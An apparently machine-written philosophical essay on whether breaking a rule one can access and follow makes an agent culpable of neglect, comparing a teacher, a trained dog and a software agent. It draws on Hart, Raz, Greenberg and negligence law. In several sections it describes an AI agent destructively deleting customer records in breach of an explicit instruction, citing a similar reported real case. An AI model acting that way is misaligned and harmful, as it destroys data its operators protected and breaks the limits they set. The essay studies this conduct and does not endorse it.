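# Culpability for breaking rules one can access and follow, in people, animals and machines

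## What the principle says

Calling someone culpable means saying they are at fault in a way that deserves blame. This is easy to judge when the wrong is deliberate, but philosophers and lawyers have had more trouble with people who cause harm unintentionally, by taking less care than they should have. Lawyers call this lack of care negligence. Greenberg's *But What Does that Say About Me?* gives the usual legal definition, in which someone owes another person a duty of care, breaches it, and the breach harms that person.

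One principle holds that whoever breaks a rule that they demonstrably can access and follow is culpable of neglect, regardless of implementation. This would extend this kind of fault well beyond human beings. "Implementation", a term from computing, means the material and mechanism that produce behaviour, whether neurons or program code. The wording seems to have no particular author, but the ideas in it are older. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, for example, tied responsibility for negligence to the capacity to do what the law requires.

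Laid out as an argument, with "agent" meaning anything that acts, the principle has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Access: the rule, and the facts that made it apply, were available to guide the agent's conduct at the time.
2. Ability: the agent has shown that it can follow the rule.
3. Breach: the agent broke the rule.
4. Indifference to makeup: nothing else about how the agent is built matters.
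5. So the agent is culpable of neglect.

"Demonstrably" is best read as requiring evidence that the agent could access the rule and follow it. A person can be at fault even when nobody could prove it, but then nobody else has good grounds for saying so. With a dog or a program, the observable record is most of the evidence available.

The premise about makeup can be read narrowly or widely. On the narrow reading, if two agents match in everything they can do, understand and feel, it makes no difference to their culpability that one of them runs on silicon. Few people would dispute that, but the conclusion doesn't follow from it, because access, ability and a breach might not be enough for culpability, whatever the agent is made of. The conclusion requires the wide reading, on which no further fact about the agent counts, so access, ability and a breach are enough by themselves. This is a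 much stronger claim, and it is easy to accept it without noticing that it goes beyond the narrow reading.

The principle is also silent about harm, which the legal definition requires. Breaking the rule is enough.

Three cases make this more concrete.

A teacher takes a class to the beach. The school requires a head count before the bus leaves, and the teacher has done one on every earlier trip, but skips it today. A pupil stays behind as the tide comes in. (The case adapts one of Greenberg's examples of negligence.)

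An owner puts food on the floor and tells a trained dog to leave it. The dog holds off while the owner watches, then eats the food when the owner turns away. Researchers have staged this scene in experiments.

In an invented example, a company tells a software agent to clear out old files, with a written instruction not to touch the customer records. The agent is built on a language model, which reads instructions in ordinary language and acts through tools such as a command line. It left the records alone on dozens of earlier jobs, but this time it deletes them. Chandler (2026) describes a very similar real case in *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company’s Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails*.

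### Causing, answering for, being to blame, having to pay

Everyday talk of "responsibility" runs together several things that come apart in cases like these.

In the thinnest sense, being responsible for something is just causing it. The bus driver who pulled out on time helped to cause the stranding, and so did the tide. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* gives the example of someone who flips a switch and sets off an explosion that they had no reason to expect. They caused it, but it is open to question whether they are morally responsible for it, or at least whether they deserve blame. Moral responsibility requires certain powers and conduct that arises from them in the right way. Normal adults may have these powers, while on the usual view very young children and non-human animals lack them.

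Duff (2009), in *Legal and Moral Responsibility*, starts from a common analysis that divides the relevant powers into control and knowledge. If you knock over a Ming vase in a friend's hall because a child charged into you and sent you stumbling, you are not to blame, since you had no control over the breakage. You are also not to blame if someone had just put the vase behind the door you opened, since you didn't know it was there and nobody could have expected you to. The ability and access premises are recognisable versions of control and knowledge, which is much of why the principle sounds familiar.

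Duff then separates having to answer for something from being to blame for it. Suppose you have driven into a neighbour's parked car. The neighbour can fairly expect an explanation, and can criticise you for walking off with a shrug, before either of you has settled whether you were at fault. You might have swerved to avoid a small boy, which is a justification: you did the right thing. Or your steering might have failed although you maintain the car conscientiously, which is an excuse: damaging the car was nothing you had good reason to do, but you weren't at fault in doing it. If all you can offer is that you weren't paying attention, you are to blame. (Swerving to avoid a snail won't do either.)

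Kelly (2018), in *What Is an Excuse?*, makes a related distinction between judging that an act is wrong and judging that the agent is to blame for it. The breach premise is a judgement of the first kind and the conclusion is a judgement of the second, so the principle proposes a very short inference from one to the other.

Liability, which means being open to a burden such as punishment or compensation, is different again because it can arise without fault. Duff's examples include a man convicted of being drunk in the highway after police officers carried him there, and a water pollution offence that people can commit with no way of knowing they are doing so. Duff thinks such convictions are unjust. Compensation is less troubling because, as Greenberg points out, a defendant can properly owe damages for negligence that does not reflect badly on them. So deciding who should pay for the deleted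 records does not settle whether anyone, or anything, deserves blame for deleting them.

### Who can be blamed at all

An excuse clears a person of blame on one occasion but leaves them open to blame on others. The teacher who passes out from heatstroke just before the count has an excuse, and will be as open to blame as anyone on the next trip. An exemption means that the agent is not a fit target for blame in general. The distinction goes back to P. F. Strawson's 1962 essay "Freedom and Resentment", though the labels are Gary Watson's. Strawson thought that resentment is a response to a lack of due regard, and that nobody can reasonably demand that regard from some agents, such as small children. People take what he called the objective attitude towards an exempt agent, seeing it as something "to be managed or handled or cured or trained". Most people already take roughly this attitude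 to a disobedient dog or a faulty program.

The principle departs furthest from ordinary practice in having no separate test for exemption. An agent is exempt from blame only if it lacks access to the rule or the ability to follow it. Any agent that has both can be blamed for breaking the rule, whatever kind of thing it is.

Philosophers have more general terms for a being's relation to morality. A moral patient matters for its own sake. Bostrom and Yudkowsky give the example of a mouse in *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*. Hurting it without strong enough reasons is wrong because of what happens to the mouse. A moral agent can act for moral reasons and be responsible for what it does. In an interview, IAI's *Animal Morality*, the philosopher Mark Rowlands argues that some animals belong to a category between these two, which he calls moral subjects. They really do act out of concern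 for others, but they are not responsible for their acts. Rowlands assumes, like most people today, that it was just silly for medieval courts to put animals on trial and execute them.

The principle fits this scheme oddly, because a program that feels nothing, and so on many views is not a moral patient, could still be culpable under it. Similarly, *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe et al., 2025) proposes that the law treat AI agents as "legal actors", which bear duties but need not have any rights. The law already does the reverse for children and some rivers, protecting them while imposing few or no duties on them. The clearest precedent for duties without rights is slavery, which O'Keefe et al. mention but reject as a model.

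### Why it attracts

The principle is appealing partly because it treats like cases alike. If the teacher is to blame for breaking a rule the teacher knew and had often followed, it seems arbitrary to excuse something else that did the same merely because of what is inside it. Bostrom and Yudkowsky defend a related idea, the Principle of Substrate Non-Discrimination, which says that two beings with the same functionality and the same conscious experience have the same moral status, even if one is made of silicon and the other of carbon. They argue that denying this would be close to racism, because what a being is made of matters no more in itself than skin colour does.

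That argument supports the principle less than it first appears to. It concerns how a being may be treated, not whether the being is at fault. It also compares only beings with the same conscious experience, whereas the wide reading of the makeup premise treats experience as irrelevant. Someone could therefore accept Bostrom and Yudkowsky's argument and still think that blame requires conscious experience.

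The other attraction is practical, since outsiders can investigate access, ability and breach. They can check whether the rule was in the handbook, or in the text the program received, and whether the agent has complied before. They can reach a verdict without settling what a dog's inner life is like, or whether a language model has one. O'Keefe et al. reason similarly about legal duties. They say that after a stabbing we should blame the stabber and not the knife. But if the knife could perceive that someone was about to use it for murder, and could retract its own blade, they think it would be perfectly reasonable to require it to do so. They add that many of the mental states that matter in law are plausibly functional. An intention, for instance, may largely consist in a disposition to do what furthers some end. In their view, whether an AI system "really" has such states may be the wrong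 question when the aim is to protect people.

Neglect suits this approach better than more serious kinds of fault would. The Model Penal Code, an influential American template for criminal law, recognises four grades of culpability: acting purposely, knowingly, recklessly and negligently. O'Keefe et al. note that all but negligence require an inquiry into the defendant's state of mind. They concede that even negligence involves some of that inquiry, since what counts as reasonable often depends on what the person knew, and the access premise raises the same question.

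The knife example is only about duty, though. It makes a good case for requiring the blade to retract, but O'Keefe et al. don't take the further step of arguing that a knife that failed to retract would deserve blame.

### What it leaves out

The premises don't account for excuses. If an armed man orders the teacher onto the bus before the count, the teacher still knows the rule, has followed it many times, and is physically able to stay and count. All the premises hold, yet hardly anyone would blame the teacher. Greenberg finds it implausible that duress excuses only those who were incapable of resisting, which counts against the reply that a threat takes away the ability to comply. The premises don't account for justifications either, such as skipping the count to pull another child out of the water.

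The obvious repair is to weaken the conclusion, so that breaking a rule one can access and follow creates only a presumption of blame, which a good enough explanation could defeat. Duff thinks answering for one's conduct generally works this way. The repair is sensible for people but hard to apply to the dog, which cannot explain its conduct, and to the software agent, which can produce text on request that may or may not be an explanation.

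The principle also leaves out motive. Strawson observed that people react differently to the same injury depending on whether it was an accident or came from contempt. Under the principle, a teacher whose mind wandered and one who couldn't be bothered get the same verdict. Greenberg thinks an unused capacity makes someone culpable only if the failure shows ill will, or too little good will. In other cases, "neglect" may be too mild a charge. A dog that waits until its owner's back is turned does not look careless, and a person who did the same would be accused of something worse than neglect. So the principle states, at most, the minimum that a rule-breaker is guilty of.

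A defender of the principle has to deny that being at fault for breaking a rule requires caring about the rule or endorsing it. Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, argues that moral responsibility requires an agent that can take its actions as its own and commit itself to them, and that language models can't do this. A thermometer that shows the wrong temperature has malfunctioned rather than made a mistake, because the reading means nothing to it. Keshet allows that people can assess a model's output as correct or incorrect, appropriate or not. On this view, they could truly report that the software agent broke its instruction and still have no more reason to blame it than to blame the thermometer. The comparison isn't decisive, because people can tell the software agent, but not a thermometer, to leave the customer records alone and find that it does so job after job.

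The last omission is an explicit premise that the rule applies to the agent. A passer-by can read a golf club's dress code through the window, and could follow it, but does nothing wrong by walking on in jeans. O'Keefe (2025), in *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?*, raises the legal version of this problem. The law currently imposes its duties on persons, so saying that AI systems should follow the law is a bit like saying that "cows should follow the law". One solution is to treat the statement that an AI system broke the law as shorthand for saying that a human who did the same would have broken it. O'Keefe prefers that the law actually impose duties on AI agents, partly because they may come to do things no human could, and the shorthand would then have no human act to refer to. The breach premise needs a similar choice between shorthand and actual duty. If the software agent broke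 its instruction only in the shorthand sense, it is hard to see how real blame could follow.

### What follows for the three cases

Taken at its word, the principle yields the same verdict three times.

The teacher is culpable because the rule was in force, the teacher knew it and had proved able to follow it on earlier trips, and the teacher didn't do the count. Forgetting doesn't change this. The tide doesn't matter either, because the teacher would be just as culpable if every pupil had happened to be on the bus, though there would be nobody to compensate.

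Under the principle, the dog is also culpable if the rule it had learned was "leave the food" and not "leave the food while I am looking". The evidence that it could comply is that it leaves the food alone when its owner is watching. The principle has no exception for dogs and no condition about whether animals can be responsible, so the dog counts as culpable under it even if Rowlands is right that no animal is responsible for anything.

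The software agent is also culpable, provided the instruction was in the text it was working from at the time and its earlier jobs show that it could comply. Calling the deletion a malfunction would not remove the blame. The agent would be at fault even if the people who built it or gave it access to the records were also at fault. One of them would still have to pay any compensation, since the program has no money.

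## Neglect as a kind of fault

A teacher can skip the head count in several ways. One teacher forgets it. Another remembers at the last moment that nobody has counted, realises a pupil might be missing, and tells the driver to go anyway because the bus is late. A third sees a pupil they dislike still down by the rocks and deliberately leaves without them. All three know the rule and have followed it on earlier trips, so under the principle they are all culpable for neglect.

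Under the Model Penal Code, people act recklessly when they consciously disregard a substantial and unjustifiable risk, and negligently when they fail to notice such a risk but should have noticed it. Greenberg (2019), in *Epistemic Responsibility and Criminal Negligence*, explains that this "should" depends on the care a reasonable person would take in the same situation, and that the Code requires a gross departure from it. One of his examples is Adomako, an English anaesthetist who missed obvious signs that the oxygen tube had come loose, and whose patient died as a result. Civil negligence requires only a lack of reasonable care under all the circumstances, according to Open Casebook's *Negligence Per Se and Res Ipsa Loquitur*. Whether care was reasonable depends mainly on how likely harm was, how serious it would have been, and how burdensome it would have been to prevent.

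Awareness separates recklessness from negligence, but it can be hard to determine. The legal philosopher Douglas Husak thinks that many forgetful people are reckless, because they still believe in the background that the risk is there. If parents who have forgotten a baby in the bath were asked where the baby is, they would realise at once that it is in danger. Greenberg replies that the test of asking people also picks out those who don't yet have the belief but would form it when asked. For example, most people would agree immediately that 98.124 is larger than 98, though hardly any of them believed it beforehand.

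"Neglect" describes at most the least of what the two worse teachers are guilty of. The teacher who took the chance saw the risk and went ahead, and the one who left the pupil on purpose wanted the result. The forgetful teacher's fault doesn't come from any such decision. So the principle is right about neglect in particular only if it is right about the teacher who forgot.

### Hart: being able to think

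In his 1961 essay "Negligence, Mens Rea, and Criminal Responsibility", H. L. A. Hart replied to lawyers who thought that punishing people for harm they had not foreseen meant punishing them without fault. (*Mens rea* is the mental element that makes an act a crime.) Hart began with an everyday case in which someone breaks a vase, says that they just didn't think, and is told that they should have thought. Outside the courts, he wrote, people blame each other "a hundred times a day" for inattention (quoted in Lacey 2016, *Responsibility without Consciousness*). He thought that if anyone is ever responsible for anything, there is no general reason to make an exception for failures to think.

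Hart argued from how people use the phrase "he could not have helped it". They say it of someone whose memory is defective, who can't tell a dangerous situation from a harmless one, or on whom repeated instructions and punishments have had no effect, but not of someone with normal faculties who failed to use them. The sceptics he was answering assumed that the phrase is true of anyone who doesn't realise what they are doing. But the capacities a person needs to obey the law include mental ones, such as remembering and paying attention, and a person can have these without using them.

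Greenberg quotes the two-question test that Hart drew from this. Did the accused fail to take precautions that any reasonable person with normal capacities would have taken in the circumstances? Could the accused have taken those precautions, given their own mental and physical capacities? Hart also required that the accused had a fair opportunity to use those capacities.

In *Elliott v. C* (1983), a 14-year-old girl of low intelligence set fire to a shed by lighting white spirit. She had not thought about the risk, and the court accepted that it would not have been obvious to her if she had. It still held her guilty of criminal damage. On Hart's test that was unjust, because she lacked the capacity to recognise the risk. Greenberg contrasts her with Sam and Ruth, a fictional couple who are bathing their small child when guests arrive early for a party. They go to say hello, meaning to come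 straight back, but become absorbed in greeting people and forget the child, who drowns. There was nothing wrong with their memories, so Hart's test allows people to blame them.

This is the principle's closest precursor, and Hart's second question covers much the same ground as the access and ability premises. But Hart also required a fair opportunity to comply, which an emergency or extreme exhaustion might take away without taking away the capacity. The principle makes no allowance for that. Hart further required that a reasonable person would have taken the precaution. The principle replaces this requirement with the mere existence of the rule, so breaking a pointless rule counts as neglect just as much as breaking a sensible one. Hart's conclusion was also more cautious. He thought he had shown that punishing negligence could be just, but left open whether the law should do it.

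### Raz: slips within one's competence

Hart's test requires judging whether someone could have done something at the moment they didn't do it, and it is unclear which facts about the person to hold fixed. These might be only their age and experience, or they might also include being tired, excited or drunk. Joseph Raz, whom Hart mentored, developed a theory that largely avoids this problem.

As Greenberg presents Raz's view, people are responsible for conduct that comes from their powers of rational agency, or powers to respond to reasons, whether those powers work properly or malfunction. Suppose a driver means to check the brakes, forgets, and runs into the car in front. The driver didn't forget for a reason, but forgetting what one intended to do is a typical malfunction of rational agency. Raz therefore holds the driver responsible for forgetting and, because of that, for the collision.

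There are two exceptions. People are not responsible while something has blocked or suspended their rational powers, as when they are asleep or drugged. Nor are they responsible for failures outside what Raz calls their "domain of secure competence", the things they have mastered and can do without excessive effort. If the driver is developing dementia, and remembering the brakes would take superhuman effort, the driver is not responsible for forgetting them.

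It isn't obvious how this applies to someone whose success varies. Greenberg adapts an example from the legal philosopher Ori Herstein about a rugby player who makes 90% of her kicks at goal but regularly misses from her own half or from close to the sideline. Herstein suggests that her domain should include only the kicks within her stable rate of success. A miss from her own half would then be outside her domain, even though she sometimes scores from there. Similarly, dozens of successful head counts at the end of quiet trips show that the teacher can count competently in those conditions, but they are weaker evidence about counting during a thunderstorm while a child is bleeding.

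Raz also offered an explanation of why it is worth holding people responsible for slips. People's sense of who they are depends partly on what they are good at. When they accept that they should have remembered something, they affirm that they are able to remember and deny that they are disabled in that respect. This reason applies only to agents with some sense of who they are, which the principle does not require.

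### The sceptics' argument

Sceptics about negligence accept that forgetful people do wrong, but claim that people who don't realise they are doing wrong are rarely to blame for it. The philosopher Gideon Rosen is one of these sceptics, and his *Responsibility and Moral Ignorance* (1999) treats the distinction between doing wrong and being responsible for it as crucial.

Larry Alexander and Kimberly Ferzan, who invented Sam and Ruth, argue that the parents lacked control. Once they had forgotten about the child, they could not make themselves remember, and the thought didn't return on its own. The criminal law works by giving people reasons to act, and a reason can't guide someone who is unaware that it applies. Alexander and Ferzan agree that Sam and Ruth have moral flaws, but deny that they are culpable for the death.

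The natural response is to look for an earlier fault. Perhaps the parents were to blame when they left the room. Michael Zimmerman and Rosen have an argument that makes this response much less helpful than it looks. Rudy, in *A capacitarian account of culpable ignorance*, works through it using Rosen's example of a surgeon who gives type B blood to a type A patient because she neglected to double-check the chart just before the operation, as standard practice requires. It goes roughly like this:

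1. The surgeon didn't know that the blood was the wrong type, so she is to blame for harming the patient only if she is to blame for not knowing.
2. Nobody has direct control over what they know or notice, so she is to blame for not knowing only if she is to blame for an earlier failure that left her ignorant. Here, that is the failure to check the chart.
3. She probably forgot the chart. If so, she didn't realise that she was failing to check it, and she is to blame for that only if she is to blame for not realising.
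4. Perhaps she should have asked a colleague to remind her. If she forgot that as well, the same question arises again. If she had no such further duty, there is nothing left to blame her for.
5. So the chain ends in blame only if, at some point, she knew that she ought to take a precaution and chose not to.

Philosophers call this backward search "tracing". Rosen concludes that original responsibility can lie only in an akratic act, one done while judging that, all things considered, one ought not to do it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018), people rarely if ever check for such an act when they blame someone, and ignorant wrongdoing may very rarely begin with one. If the sceptics are right, most ordinary blame is unfounded. They also apply the argument to moral ignorance. On their view, a man who grew up in a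 violently sexist society and sincerely believes that he may hurt women is blameless unless he at some point knowingly refused to question that belief.

Finding an earlier failure behind a negligent act may not explain why negligence itself is culpable. *Minding Negligence* discusses Jeri Montgomery, a Texan driver who was talking on her phone in 2008 when she noticed that she was passing a highway entrance. She swerved towards it and cut off a pickup truck, causing a crash that killed someone in a third vehicle. A court convicted her of criminally negligent homicide. If she knew at some earlier point that her phone habit could lead to such a crash and did nothing about it, she was reckless then, rather than negligent. If she never thought of it, the earlier failure was also negligent, and we still have to ask whether she was culpable for it.

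Michael Moore and Heidi Hurd rely less on the negligent person's lack of awareness by itself. They treat it as a reason to ask what else could make the person culpable, and they reject the proposals they consider. In their view, negligence is a mixture of clumsiness, stupidity, weakness and selfishness. These traits may justify a low opinion of someone, but Moore and Hurd think a defect of character is different from a culpable act.

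If the sceptics are right, the forgetful teacher would usually be blameless. Teachers would be to blame only if they knew they were skipping the count, or had knowingly let themselves become likely to forget it. This would be a problem for the principle, because it would then assign blame correctly mainly in cases that shouldn't be called neglect.

### The capacity theorists' replies

Greenberg answers Alexander and Ferzan on Hart's behalf. Sam and Ruth failed to use their memories, but it doesn't follow that they had lost the ability to use them. Nobody can think of something while not thinking of it, just as nobody can sing while staying silent, but this is a point of logic that has no bearing on what Sam and Ruth were capable of.

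Rudy attacks the second step of the surgeon argument. The sceptics assume that controlling something means doing it intentionally and in full awareness of its moral character. Remembering is not an intentional action, so on that definition nobody has direct control over whether they remember. Rudy proposes instead that people have direct control over something if they have the mental and moral abilities to make it happen and a fair opportunity to use them. A surgeon with a working memory, on an ordinary day, has that kind of control over remembering the chart. The chain of blame therefore stops at the forgotten chart and needs no earlier act of knowing wrongdoing. Rudy admits that this argument won't move a sceptic who insists on the stricter definition. The argument is meant for people who find the sceptics' conclusion hard to accept and want to know whether they can consistently reject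 it while still tying responsibility to control.

To decide whether someone had a capacity they didn't use, Rudy presumes that any apparently normal adult had it unless there is evidence against it. In the surgeon's case, that evidence could be a neurological disease that damaged her memory, a record of nearly always forgetting the chart, or a third twelve-hour shift in a row. The principle is stricter, because the word "demonstrably" requires positive evidence of ability. This makes little practical difference for adult humans. It matters more for dogs and programs, because there is no established idea of what a normal one can do that would justify the same presumption.

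Other critics keep the requirement of awareness but relax it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the view that a background belief is enough. People who decide to go to the park may be thinking only that they need a break, but their belief that the park is pleasant can still be among their reasons. Similarly, someone planning an attack may be thinking only about how to avoid detection while believing, in the background, that the attack is wrong. This view also prevents people from avoiding blame by never considering whether they are acting wrongly, which they could do if only conscious beliefs counted. But it helps less with genuine forgetting if Greenberg is right that Sam and Ruth no longer had even a background belief that their child was in danger.

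George Sher has a different complaint, on Lacey's account of his book *Who Knew?*. He thinks the demand for awareness confuses the point of view of the person acting with that of the people who judge them. While acting, people can't be expected to respond to things they are unaware of. But others who blame them afterwards can properly take more into account, including evidence that the person had and missed.

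*Minding Negligence* answers another sceptical objection to Hart. The objection is that if Montgomery already realised her driving was dangerous, it was too late for her to bring about that realisation, and if she didn't, she had no reason to try. The paper replies that negligent people are still mentally active. Montgomery's executive functions, the processes that direct attention and coordinate action, were dealing with the features of the road that made the manoeuvre dangerous, even though she didn't appreciate the danger. There was therefore an actual mental state to assess, as well as the one she should have had. This seems right for a driver in the middle of a manoeuvre, but it is less convincing for a teacher who is chatting to the bus driver when the count fails to come to mind.

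Together, these replies make it hard to maintain that being unaware is always an excuse. But even if being unaware doesn't excuse the forgetful teacher, it doesn't follow that the teacher deserves blame.

### Does an unused capacity reflect badly on anyone?

The legal theorist Andrew Simester accepts that people who couldn't have done better are not to blame. But he argues against Hart that being able to do better only makes someone open to assessment. As Greenberg explains it, blaming someone involves moving from judging that an act was bad to judging the person who did it, and that move needs a justification. Hart's first question establishes that the act fell short of a standard, and his second rules out incapacity as an explanation. Neither addresses why the person missed the chance to avoid harm.

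The principle has the same gap. When an agent breaks a rule it can access and follow, something has gone wrong, and the cause is neither ignorance of the rule nor inability to follow it. Under the principle, the agent is then culpable whatever the cause was.

Marcia Baron, who defends Hart, doesn't think anything is missing. She holds that people who do wrong without an excuse are culpable by default. She adds that if blame does need a positive ground, failing to take elementary precautions that one could and should have taken seems like a good one. Greenberg concedes that this is hard to answer in the abstract, so he turns to cases.

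In *State v. Williams* (1971), a Native American couple in Washington State didn't take their infant son to a doctor because they thought he only had a toothache. They also feared, realistically at the time, that the authorities would take him away. The tooth became gangrenous and he died, and a court convicted them of manslaughter. They had recognised illness and found medical care for him before, so they had the capacity to do so this time. Greenberg considers this tragic but understandable wishful thinking and doesn't think they deserved blame.

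Greenberg compares the Williamses with a couple invented by the legal scholar Stephen Garvey, wealthy social climbers who have some inkling that their child's life is in danger. They are too preoccupied with planning a party to come to believe it, and the child dies. Like the Williamses, they had the capacity to recognise the danger and failed to use it. It may even have been as hard for them to see past their self-absorption as it was for the Williamses to see past their fear. Greenberg still thinks the social climbers are culpable and the Williamses are not.

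Hart's defenders could say that the Williamses lacked a fair opportunity, and Raz could say that they were responsible but had an excuse. Greenberg responds that these answers explain nothing without an independent account of which opportunities are fair and which excuses are good. Without that account, the theorist has first decided who is to blame and then chosen the label.

Greenberg's other cases are more contentious. Sher describes a mother who leaves the family dog in the car on a hot day while she collects her children from school, as she has often done without trouble. This time she spends hours sorting out a muddle over misbehaviour and punishment and forgets the dog, which collapses from the heat. Randolph Clarke describes forgetting to buy milk on the way home because he was thinking about a philosophical problem. Greenberg thinks blame is inappropriate in both cases, but Sher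 and Clarke offered them as examples of blameworthy people.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Neil Levy and Matthew Talbert's suggestion that people who blame the forgetful wrongly infer a lack of concern from the bad outcome. But it also reports a 2019 study by Samuel Murray and colleagues in which people's judgments of responsibility for forgetting depended mainly on whether the person had an adequate opportunity to remember, rather than on how much concern they had shown. Everyday blame may therefore be closer to Hart's view, and to the principle, than to Greenberg's, though it could still be unfair. The contrast between the two sets of parents is also harder to explain away as a reaction to the outcome than the hot car case is, because the outcome was the same for both sets of parents.

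### Adding a quality-of-will condition

Greenberg repairs Raz's account by making it one of two conditions that are sufficient for culpability together, but not alone. The first, from Raz, is that the conduct must come from the agent's powers to respond to reasons, whether working or malfunctioning, within the agent's domain of secure competence. The second, which Greenberg adds, is that the conduct must show ill will or insufficient good will.

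Ill will requires a purpose, so negligence can meet the added condition only through a lack of concern. Forgetting can show a lack of concern because what people care about affects what they notice and remember. Greenberg borrows Duff's example of a bridegroom who misses his wedding because he is out drinking with friends and has forgotten about it. People also forget appointments with acquaintances they would rather not see.

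The forgetful teacher's case can be told in two versions. In one, a pupil cuts a foot just before the class boards. The teacher cleans the wound, calms the child and rings a parent, and never thinks of the count. In the other, the teacher has treated the trip as a nuisance all day, spends the last half hour on the phone making plans for the evening, and never thinks of the count either. Neither teacher realizes they are breaking the rule, and both have the same record of following it.

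Without the quality-of-will condition, both teachers are culpable. Hart could distinguish them only by arguing that the injury left one teacher without a fair opportunity to count, which is hard to defend if the foot was bandaged ten minutes before the bus left. With the condition, only the teacher on the phone is culpable, because that teacher forgot to count through not caring enough about the pupils. The teacher who was looking after a pupil would still owe the stranded child's family an explanation and presumably an apology.

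Greenberg cites *Kingston* (1994) to explain why the capacity condition is still needed. In that case, a blackmailer gave a man disinhibiting drugs, and the man then committed an indecent assault that he said he would not otherwise have committed. The assault expressed desires he already had, but Greenberg still thinks it unjust to punish him because the drugs had blocked his capacity to respond to reasons.

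The repair has problems of its own. *Minding Negligence* asks whether a lapse must be evidence of a lack of concern to "manifest" it, or whether it is enough that the lack of concern caused the lapse. Sufficient concern is also less than perfect concern, so people who care enough will still sometimes create unjustified risks, and on this account they are not to blame for them. Moore and Hurd's point about character applies here too. Even if the teacher on the phone is a worse person than the one with the bandage, it does not follow that forgetting the count was a culpable act.

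Greenberg mentions a milder proposal, by Daniel Miller, that capacity determines whether someone is blameworthy and quality of will determines how much. Both teachers would then be to blame, one slightly and the other seriously. A defender of the principle could accept this and give up only the idea that culpability is equally serious in every case. The defender would have to give up more to accept Greenberg's version, because we can't tell from a rulebook and a record of past compliance how much an agent cares, or whether a dog or a program cares about anyone at all.

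### Negligence per se and its excuses

American civil courts sometimes make an inference much like the principle's. Normally a jury must decide whether the defendant took reasonable care, but under the doctrine of negligence per se (negligence "in itself"), breaking a safety law can settle the matter. Section 14 of the *Restatement (3d) on Torts* (2010), an influential summary of the law on civil wrongs, states that people are negligent if, without excuse, they violate a statute meant to prevent the type of accident they cause and to protect the class of people the victim belongs to. CALI's *Negligence Per Se and Res Ipsa Loquitur*, a chapter of a casebook for law students, justifies the doctrine on the grounds that the legislature has already specified what care requires.

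Courts enforce these limits. In *Gorris v. Scott*, a nineteenth-century English case, a storm washed sheep off a ship whose owner had not provided the pens that the law required. The claim failed because the pens were meant to stop disease spreading between animals. The casebook includes *McCarthy v. Weathervane Seafoods* (2011), about a repairman who fell from a ladder behind a restaurant. One of the statutes he relied on applied only to public employers, so the restaurant could not have broken it. The principle has no such limits on whose rule it is or what the rule is for.

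States also disagree about whether a breach is conclusive proof of negligence or only evidence for the jury to consider. In *Civic v. Signature Collision Centers* (2019), a woman who fell at a gap between a landing and a ramp wanted the judge to tell the jury that a breach of the building code *was* negligence. The judge told them that they could treat it as evidence of negligence, and the District of Columbia's appeal court agreed. The principle could be softened in the same way, so that breaking a rule one can follow is only evidence of neglect.

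Negligence per se is a precedent for liability rather than for blame, since a finding of it helps to decide who pays compensation. That may be why the doctrine has no quality-of-will condition. None of the five excuses in section 15 of the *Restatement* depends on how much the defendant cared.

Two of the excuses concern access. A violation is excused if the person neither knew nor should have known the facts that made the statute apply, as with a driver whose rear light failed a minute ago. The "should have known" condition is consistent with Hart's view rather than the sceptics', since merely failing to notice is not enough for an excuse. Ignorance of the statute alone is not a listed excuse, but a violation is excused if it results from the confusing way in which the public is told what the statute requires. The principle covers both situations, provided that "access" means more than being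 able to obtain the text of a rule.

Another excuse applies when the violation is reasonable in light of the person's childhood, physical disability or physical incapacitation. The ability premise covers most of these cases. An older list, from 1965, calls the excuse incapacity, which LSU Law's *Restatement 6.04* suggests might include a blind man who unknowingly walks through a red light, though his problem is one of access. Childhood fits the principle less well. A nine-year-old who cycles through a red light may know the rule and have obeyed it all week. A court can ask whether the lapse was reasonable for a child of that age, but under the principle the week of obedience counts against the child.

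The principle has no counterpart to the excuse for cases where following a rule would be more dangerous than breaking it, and it needs one. If lightning is striking the beach, a teacher should get everyone onto the bus and away, and count them later. The same excuse would apply if an armed man ordered the teacher onto the bus, since the *Restatement* includes danger to the person who breaks the rule. It would not cover a threat to the teacher's job, because the danger has to be physical.

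The remaining excuse, and the most important one for the principle, is that the person took reasonable care to comply. Suppose a bus must not leave without every pupil. The teacher counts twice and gets the right number both times, but only because a child from another school has slipped in among the class, and the bus leaves with a pupil missing. The teacher knew the rule, had always managed to follow it, and has now broken it, so all the premises hold. Yet there was no neglect, because neglect means failing to take care. Without this excuse, the principle would count careful but unlucky agents as neglectful. Even an agent that succeeds 99 times in 100 will eventually break the rule, and the breach alone doesn't show whether it was careless that time.

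## Having access to a rule

One teacher has never opened the school handbook that contains the head-count rule. Another can recite the rule, would apply it to a ferry as readily as to a bus, and can explain what it is for. It would be odd to say that they have the same access to it. But the access premise requires only that the rule was available to guide the agent, and "available" could mean several things:

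1. Exposure: the agent has encountered the rule, for example by hearing it or receiving a text that contains it.
2. Discrimination: the agent can tell permitted acts from forbidden ones in situations it has trained on.
3. Statement: the agent can say what the rule is.
4. Application: the agent can work out what the rule requires in new situations.
5. Understanding: the agent grasps why the rule holds.

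These grades aren't strictly ordered. Many people can recite football's offside rule but can't spot a player who is offside, and native speakers apply rules of grammar they can't state.

The teacher at the beach has all five kinds of access. Forgetting the count doesn't remove them if Hart is right that people keep capacities they fail to use.

The dog has heard "leave it" many times and leaves food alone in the kitchen, where it learned the command. It can't state the rule, and it might not apply it to a sandwich that a stranger drops in the park. It presumably doesn't know why its owner wants the food left on the floor.

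The software agent received its instruction in writing, could repeat it on request, and had left the customer records alone on dozens of jobs. It is less certain that the agent could apply the instruction here, because this may have been the first job in which the records were in a folder labelled "old backups". The agent could also write a fluent paragraph about why customer records matter, but it is a further question whether that amounts to understanding.

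Exposure to a rule is not enough for culpability, since even a dog can be exposed to the highway code by hearing it read aloud. Being able to state the rule is neither necessary nor sufficient. The agent seems to need the ability to recognise that the particular act broke the rule. In a familiar situation, it only has to be able to tell permitted acts from forbidden ones, but in an unfamiliar situation it has to be able to apply the rule to new cases. The grade of access required therefore varies between breaches, and a record of compliance in familiar situations may not show that the agent had enough access in an unfamiliar one.

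House rules and instructions don't generally require people to understand their purpose. An employee who uses the wrong entrance can be at fault without knowing why the company keeps that entrance for deliveries. But understanding a rule's purpose often helps people apply it. Suppose a rule tells a teacher to count the pupils on "the bus", but the class goes home in two minibuses. A teacher who knows what the count is for will count the pupils in both.

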